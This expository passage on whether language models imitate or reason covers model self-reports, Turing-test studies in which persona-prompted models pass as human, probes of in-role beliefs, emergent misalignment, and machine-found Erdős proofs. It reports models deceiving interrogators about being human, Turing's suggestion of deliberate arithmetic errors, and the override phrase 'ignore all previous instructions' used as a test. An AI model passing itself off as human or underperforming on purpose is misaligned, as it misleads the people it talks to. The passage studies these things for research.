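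This suggests a reason for the wrong explanation of 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent inside it in that order, so intermediate results can take a form the model can report. The two paths to 95 consist of partial facts such as "near 92" and "ends in 5", which may have no such pattern. This explanation is untested. Replacing number words often failed to change the models' answers, and the researchers don't know whether the models calculate with small numbers elsewhere or the technique misses the relevant patterns.

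In the sports experiment, changing the model's internal activity from "soccer" to "rugby" changed its report to match. That should not have happened if a model's reports about itself depended only on imitating what people usually write. Some of what a model reports about itself therefore depends on its internal state, even though its explanation of the sum was wrong.

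## The Turing test and models told to act as people

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the explanation a person would have given. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their ability to answer as a person would. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, and replaces it with a game of imitation.

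### Turing's game and ELIZA

In Turing's game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that this makes the man's success rate the standard. If interrogators picked out the woman in 80 per cent of the games between people, a machine would pass by fooling them in 20 per cent. In most later tests, the interrogator has to decide which of two partners is human, and the standard is 50 per cent, the result of guessing.

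Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, not the standard for passing. But the organisers of a 2014 contest used it as the standard when they announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues say this may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

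Turing argued that if we can't tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling one intelligent and not the other. He didn't make passing the test a requirement for intelligence, because a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game. The interrogator could ask about anything, including poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing may not have intended that error, but he wrote that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would give it away.

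ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot with hand-written rules, showed how little it can take to seem human. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT gave it a list of keywords, with templates for taking a sentence apart and putting a reply together. One template matches any sentence with "you" followed later by "me", and copies the words in between into a question. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA replies, "What makes you think I hate you?" If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". In its best-known script it plays a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going with questions without knowing anything about the world. Some users still felt that it understood them, and researchers now call the tendency to see human qualities in simple programs the "ELIZA effect". Weizenbaum objected to treating ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

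### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen compared ELIZA with three language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted side by side with another participant and a machine, and had five minutes to decide which partner was human. Both partners tried to seem human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

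Each language model received one of two prompts. The shorter prompt told it that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the participants' instructions and some recent news. The longer prompt added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

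| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A result near 50 per cent could also mean that the interrogators weren't paying attention. But the same interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in 77 per cent of its games, which suggests that they were.

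GPT-4.5, when told to play an introverted 19-year-old, was judged to be the human in more than 50 per cent of games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that by the logic of the test, a machine should never do better than 50 per cent, the score it would get if interrogators could not tell it from a person. An interrogator who always chose the partner who seemed *less* human as the person would have been right about GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge the point but reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. They suggest that interrogators compare each partner with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. A machine can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does, especially if only the machine has been told how to act.

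The interrogators rarely asked the questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

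### What the persona prompt changed

GPT-4.5's result fell from 73 to 36 per cent when the researchers left out the persona, although the model's parameters were the same, so the result can't be a measure of its general intelligence. GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate, did no better than a set of templates from the 1960s. The winning persona wasn't especially clever either. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, much as Turing had expected of a machine doing sums.

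Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a prompt undermines the result, since every AI system needs instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This fairly answers the charge of cheating. But the shorter prompt stated the goal, and the models didn't work out how to reach it. Bergen concluded that the models could seem human but were less able to figure out what that requires.

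A later experiment casts doubt on that conclusion for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish, expecting a model to do worse in a language with less training text. They described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It wrote instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and forgotten details, and to avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. After 36 games, 17 judges had identified the human correctly, 16 had chosen the model and three were undecided. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only two of the 23 judgments they made on that basis were correct, because the model had usually written the colloquial answer.

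GPT-5.2 could therefore work out what makes text seem human, at least when asked to do this as a separate task. The sample is small, though, and judges who are right about two times out of three could have produced the same numbers. The researchers also had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

Two other tests allowed more time. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the persona prompt, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMA in 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. They did not repeat the comparison without a persona. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, but only one interrogator in 37 games mistook the machine for the person. They suggest that short time limits explain the earlier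 passes. But they tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, so the difference may come from the model instead of the extra time, and their result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The imitation account predicted the main finding, that a model's success depends on the character it is prompted to play. The intelligence account needs an added assumption, that the model already had the ability and the prompt only brought it out. This is plausible, since people also do better when they know what an examiner wants, but if it is true, a failed Turing test is weak evidence about a model's intelligence. On the automation account, the result matters mainly because of how people could use it. Jones and Bergen warn of "counterfeit people" who take over short conversations without the other person knowing, whether for honest purposes or for fraud.

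### Text, characters, ghosts and culture

People who agree that language models imitate something disagree about what it is. Emily Bender thinks they imitate the form of language, the way people string words together. Her answer is the closest to what the training loss measures, but it doesn't explain why a few lines about an introvert in the prompt change so much else in the text that follows.

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot plays characters. They used the example of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it. A person settles on an object at the start, but a chatbot can say it has thought of one without having done so, and just give answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object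 that also fits all the earlier answers. In their view, a conversation likewise leaves many characters possible, and each reply narrows the range. A current model might behave differently if it first wrote its choice of object into its reasoning tokens, because every later answer could then depend on that choice.

The pseudonymous writer janus had made a similar distinction in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that happen under those laws. A character can have a goal, but it doesn't follow that the model has one.

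Researchers at Anthropic made the idea more definite in 2026 with the "persona selection model". As *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes it, a language model constantly selects the persona that best fits its context, because pretraining has inclined it to play the role of the text's author.

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, described language models as "ghosts" in October 2025. He argued that they come from imitating documents people have put on the internet, whereas animals come from evolution. This difference may help explain why a model's abilities can be so uneven by human standards. A model starts with whatever people wrote down, so it need not learn to walk or recognise faces before it can prove theorems, as a person does.

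Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans moved further from comparing models to people in a 2025 article in *Science*, which classed large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that many others have gathered. Gopnik has compared asking whether a model is intelligent to asking whether a library is. The comparison works well for a model that answers questions, but less well once a harness gives the model tools and a task, because libraries don't carry out tasks. Whether a model can do better than the people whose work it draws on is a separate question.

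These answers overlap, since documents have authors and a culture consists largely of what people have passed on, but they lead to different expectations about individuals. If a model's strength is pooled culture, it should be better at playing a typical person than a particular one. Wellyanto and colleagues examined this with a "personal imitation game", in which a system posed as one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages. The judges, who were friends and colleagues, chose the system over friends also posing as the author in 7 of 10 rounds. They chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

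They also cite a much larger set of studies in which other researchers built "digital twins" of people from more than 500 survey answers each. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20, or about 4 per cent of the variation (0.20²). A model can thus match a population's answers overall but predict each person's poorly, at least when it has only survey data.

### Whether a model believes what its character says

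If a model can play anyone, its statements in a role may not reflect anything it treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having models play historical figures. A model in the role of Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA. It also asserts that light travels through a substance called the aether, a theory that scientists of the time accepted and physicists later rejected.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers like those used on Othello-GPT, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They scaled the results so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far each way of creating a character moved the character's false beliefs towards 1. They also tested behaviour by inserting a claim as the model's own statement and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they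 asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

System prompts produced convincing characters, and Llama 3.3 stayed in character every time it was asked about its name, birthplace and occupation. But neither prompting nor further training on 300 in-character answers changed the internal scores much. A more thorough method, "open character training", had a larger effect. It trains the model on a short description of the character's outlook, examples of what the character would and wouldn't say, and the character's descriptions of itself.

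For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models trained on harmful examples from a narrow field, such as bad medical advice, in the last row of the table. Other researchers had found that this training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a result they call "emergent misalignment". All figures are for Llama 3.3.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
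|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the last row uses different false claims and its shift is for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Still, the differences are large. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that light training selects a character the model already contains, while training on harmful examples changes what the model treats as true.

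Emergent misalignment also helps to show whether models imitate text or characters. If a model only copied the wording of bad medical advice, its statements about history would not change. A shift towards the kind of character who gives such advice could change its answers on both subjects. However, the misaligned Llama gave harmful answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions.

The probes may respond to how plausible a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than to anything like belief. The researchers admit this, and use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe scores and the behaviour together. A model is somewhat more likely to stand by a statement with a higher score, with an average correlation of 0.21. The study is good evidence that a persona set up by a prompt can say one thing while the network represents another. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot's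 default persona, because developers create that persona with far more training than a prompt or 300 examples, and none of the characters studied was an ordinary assistant.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Many critics argue that because a language model imitates reasoning, it doesn't really reason. The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this inference in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Some replied that the whole room understands, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules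 and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet. The example is convincing because wetness is a physical effect. But a calculator that simulates a person adding numbers produces a real sum, and a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves. Whether a simulation of thinking would really think therefore depends largely on whether thinking is more like rain or more like adding. Searle thought it was more like rain, because he believed the brain's biology produces understanding, as the stomach's produces digestion.

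Searle's argument doesn't imply that a machine will fail at anything, so nobody can use it to predict what language models will be unable to do. The man in the room answers every question perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller expected their octopus to give itself away.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reject this inference for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They accept that "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but argue that it does not fit reasoning models, which imitate the way people think out loud and then use what they have written to test an approach, find errors and try another. They conclude that this simulated reasoning is one of the kinds of reasoning that people also do. In support, they cite a mathematical result that networks of this design can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate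 steps than when they must answer at once. The written steps can therefore contribute to the solution as well as describe it.

Kempt and Lavie also accept that the models lack contact with the world and that their reasoning is brittle. Critics they discuss argue that people reason from expectations about causes, which let them reject impossible claims, while a model has only patterns in data. That may explain some errors of common sense, but the difference is one of degree if a network can build an internal representation of a game board from lists of moves. A greater difficulty for Kempt and Lavie is that the steps a model writes don't always report what it did, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. Claude wrote that account after giving its answer, so it couldn't have contributed to that answer. Their argument applies only where the answer depends on the written steps.

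In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues that people have long dismissed evidence of intelligence as "mere mimicry". He says they decide beforehand that some being can't be intelligent, see it do something that would count as intelligent in others, and call the behaviour imitation. His human example is the poet Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston, whose work some white readers refused to accept as evidence of talent. He also cites bumblebees that learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee. When they were alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away, so they had learned the goal of the action instead of copying the movement.

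Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The evidence should be measurable, and it should also count as evidence in a person or an animal. This is a reasonable demand, and some sceptics have met it. In the early 1900s a German horse, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was taking cues from its questioners, so he tested it with questioners who didn't know the answer. Correct answers would have shown that he was wrong, but the horse failed.

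The comparison with animals is weak in one respect, because a model's training text may contain the test a researcher gives it, along with the answers, while animals can't read about the experiments done on them. Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when critics dismiss a machine's success because of its training data, since nobody disqualifies people for having gone to school. Suspicion about a particular result is often justified, though, as he allows. He also accepts doubts about whether models have contact with the world or act on their own, and he makes his strongest claims for complete systems with tools and memory, not for models that have only been pretrained.

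Whether imitating an ability rules out having it depends on the ability. It doesn't for abilities that we judge by their product, such as adding, translating, programming and proving theorems. An imitation of a proof is a real proof if every line is valid, and a gap would invalidate it just as it would invalidate a mathematician's proof.

Planning and reasoning also depend on how the result comes about, so inferring them from the output may be right in one case and wrong in another. Claude had planned its rhyming couplet, but it hadn't added 36 and 59 in the way it described, though its text was equally convincing both times.

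The step is more plausible for beliefs and promises. An actor who says "I do" in a stage wedding isn't married afterwards, however well she says it. Similarly, the aether claim is part of the Darwin role, and the model usually drops it when someone objects. After heavier character training, the model defends such claims more often than not, which makes it harder to justify calling them only part of a role.

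The case for the step is strongest when a model talks about experiences. A persona that mentions its weekend at the lake is describing something that never happened. Even a convincing description of fear or love is poor evidence that a model feels them, because people have written so much about both that a model could learn to describe them without feeling either. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful for spotting a machine. Experts may do better when they ask about their own field. Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, a language model could reproduce the facts and slang of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about being afraid on the rock.

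## Weak chess players and an Erdős problem: can an imitator surpass what it imitates?

A model that plays a rock climber depends on what climbers have written, so we might expect it to know no more about climbing than they do. People often claim that language models in general can at best match the people whose output they were trained on. Chess is a good test of this claim because players have ratings, so we can compare a network with everyone it learned from.

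### Learning from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on games from the chess website Lichess. One network's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players rated up to 1300 and the third's from players rated up to 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in written records of games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records included each game's result but no boards, rules or ratings. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against three settings of the chess program Stockfish.

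At a temperature of 0.001, where the software almost always takes the likeliest token, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95 per cent. The third network did not surpass its limit of 1500, and at temperature 1 none of the networks surpassed its own limit.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among nine other moves. A faithful imitator also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others 6.7 per cent. Lowering the temperature to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best move's probability rises to 80 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.3 per cent at 0.25. A network that always takes the most likely move plays the best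 one every time, although no player in the data does.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, and prove that a faithful imitator can't achieve the same. If k players contribute equally to the data in every position, and R is a player's average result, then

R(imitator) = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)) / k ≤ R(best player)

because an average can't be higher than its largest item. The vote can also combine specialists. Suppose one player always finds the best opening move but chooses at random among ten moves in the endgame, and another does the reverse. The best move then has 55 per cent of the weight in both phases, so the likeliest-move rule plays both perfectly.

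Always taking the likeliest move does harm when players share a mistake. If half the players always make the same blunder and the other half play as in the first example, the best move is played only 20 per cent of the time and the blunder at least 50 per cent. A network that always takes the likeliest move then blunders every time, while one that chooses each move as often as the players do still finds the best move one time in five.

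This may be why the third network failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, but that players rated 1500 make less varied mistakes. In common positions, the moves in the third network's data were less varied than those in the other two sets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared just three data sets and could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times.

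In real games, the lower temperature made less difference than in the example. The network with the 1000 limit played Stockfish's top move 22.6 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6 per cent at 0.001. The improvement came mainly from a few positions where a mistake would have seriously hurt its chances.

The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can't surpass the individuals it imitates. The result still fits the imitation account if the model imitates a crowd and the software selects the crowd's most common move. But most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the network can't just count how often players chose each move and has to extend what it learned from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

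### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Another argument against the ceiling concerns the training goal. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asked whether predicting all the text on the internet ever requires more intelligence than its smartest author had. His example was a list in which each line contains the product of two primes, followed by the two primes.

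A line of training text might be "8,051, 83, 97". Its writer chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A network that processes the line from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to work out the factors. If it has learned only that the smaller factor is one of the 24 primes below 90, and gives each an equal probability, its loss on that number is 3.18 (ln 24). A network that can factor the product has a loss of zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy for a computer, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Training a network to predict such lines therefore rewards an ability to factor that the writer didn't need.

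In a small example from a real model, Claude had to do addition to predict the year in the journal citation, a year that the author could copy.

Yudkowsky's argument is limited because a network may fail to meet a demanding training goal. Training lowers the loss only as far as the network's size, the data and small adjustments to the parameters allow, and rewarding a network for factoring doesn't make large numbers easier to factor. Such lists are also rare, so guessing raises the network's average loss only slightly. The network trained on planetary orbits would also have benefited from an exact method, but it learned an inexact one that predicted well enough.

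A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show. Even if a chess network could always find the best move, training it to predict the games of weak players would still reward it for giving their blunders a high probability. Predicting these games well can thus require more skill than the players have, even though moves drawn from the predictions are no better than theirs. Human ability therefore sets no upper limit on what pretraining can reward, but tests are needed to establish whether a model has exceeded that ability.

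### What problem 1196 asks

Mathematical problems that nobody has solved provide such a test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website that lists 1,217. Number 1196 is a conjecture that Erdős made with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in the 1960s. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, 4, 5, 6 and 7 form a primitive set, but 4, 5, 6 and 8 don't, because 4 divides 8. Each set A has a score:

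f(A) = Σ 1 / (a × ln a)

where the sum runs over every number a in the set. The set of 4, 5, 6 and 7 scores 0.47. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, which is the highest possible score, as Jared Lichtman of Stanford University proved in his doctoral work. The conjecture says that if every number in a primitive set is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as x grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, but the best limit he could establish was about 1.399.

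In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available through ChatGPT, produced a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, describe the method as a random walk through the whole numbers. At each step, the walk divides the current number n by a power of one of its primes p, with probability

ln p / ln n

for each power that divides n. From 12, the walk can divide by 2 and reach 6 (28 per cent), divide by 4 and reach 3 (28 per cent), or divide by 3 and reach 4 (44 per cent). These probabilities add up to 1 because ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 12.

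Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If we can make the walks visit each large number n with probability almost exactly 1/(n × ln n), the score of the set can't be much more than 1. The proof shows that the excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by ln x.

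### Who supplied the proof

According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, sometimes gave Erdős problems to ChatGPT to see what it would produce. It says he entered this one in a single prompt without knowing its history. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he gave the model only the problem statement. The solution took about 80 minutes and the write-up about 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

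Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof and made its main idea clearer.

In the joint paper, Alexeev and colleagues credit an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro with the initial proof of problem 1196, and a similar run with a proof of problem 1217. People supplied the random walk and two of the supporting results for a new proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and the model helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs.

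A program has also checked a version of the proof of 1196. The company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small piece of classical software, verifies every step, so the check doesn't depend on trusting a language model. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in a report on later results.

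The proof for problem 1196 is unlikely to have been in the training text. Lichtman had worked on the problem, and Alexeev and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method for such problems since Erdős's first paper on them in 1935. The possibility needs checking because in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in print. Barreto, a co-author of the paper on problem 1196, told other mathematicians that he would soon join OpenAI, but anyone can examine the proof and the Lean check.

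Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that this was a slight wrong turn. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. Tao also said the problem may have been easier than people thought. The result shows that a model can find something no person had found, but given his comments, it doesn't show that the model is a better mathematician than Lichtman or Tao.

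Majority voting alone can't explain the Erdős proof. The experts shared a wrong first step, like the blunder that half the chess players make, and a system that always copied the most common first step would have repeated it. Explaining the proof as imitation requires assuming that the model imitates how mathematicians combine known techniques, not only what they have done with this problem. The intelligence account predicts such a result more directly, though whether one proof amounts to intelligence depends on the definition.

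### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Price had tried other problems too, and one success means little without knowing how many attempts failed. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra in August 2026, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many.

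Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives this missing number for one set of problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked Bloom to choose the most significant and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, and he chose 68. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean.

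GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
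|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The total cost was over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck explains little of those results. Luck may have mattered more for 548 and 571.

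The 3 per cent probably understates how often Astra can find a proof, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than writing it in ordinary prose. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version also had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The figure also comes from one set of problems in the areas that interested Erdős, so it may not apply to mathematics in general.

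The 3 per cent figure also dates quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so we can't compare it directly with the 3 per cent. No solution to any of the 68 was known in August, so the models could not have copied one from their training text. The two solutions from the fixed-budget run are therefore enough to refute a strict ceiling. The models failed on most of the problems, so work at this level was still uncommon for them, as it is for mathematicians, who had solved none of the 68 by then.

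### Rewards that don't depend on human text

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is one way to move a model away from what people usually write. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models this way since o1, but it hasn't shown which part of the training made the proof of problem 1196 possible.

Suppose people try a standard method on some kind of problem 99 per cent of the time, and it always fails. The other 1 per cent of the time, they use an unusual method, which works. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce these proportions, and a low temperature makes it use the standard method even more often. If the model gets eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, there is about an 8 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁸) that at least one uses the unusual method. Each success makes the model more likely to use that method again, so over many problems it can become the model's usual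 choice.

The model then tends to use a method that people rarely use, and it learned to do so from its own attempts, so neither "likely in the training text" nor "imitation" describes the result well. People still supply the problems and the checks, and the model's first attempts depend on what it learned from human text. This kind of training works only where a check exists, which is why Andrej Karpathy argues that language models best automate what people can verify.

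The example also suggests a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. If the model would use the unusual method only once in a billion attempts, it will almost certainly never try it during training, so there will be nothing to reward. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

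1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics problems. They also tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

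| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The original model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, which suggests it could have produced them itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

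Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, although a model may guess the right answer when it has 256 attempts. The researchers checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems, and in most cases the original model had reached the answer by at least one valid route. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is hard to pass all the tests by luck.

Later papers found the same pattern in other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while its score over 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, but these were easy cases, since it succeeded in 23.5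 per cent of single attempts. The paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

The other side argues that combining skills can produce a new one. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves the individual steps of a task, and the model can then complete chains of steps it could not complete before. If a model gets each step of a 30-step problem right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a billion attempts (0.5³⁰). If training raises the rate to 95 per cent per step, the model succeeds in 21 per cent of attempts (0.95³⁰). No single step is new, but the original model would in practice never have solved the problem.

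Experiments provide some support for this. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three, which they had not practised, than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 69 per cent, against 40 per cent with ordinary training, for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78 per cent against 58 for one with 30 billion. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same chains with enough attempts.

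In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also looked at the form of the solutions. They used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 to make 26. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures they had not practised, though some deeply nested structures remained difficult. The pass@k score alone would not show this, because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them.

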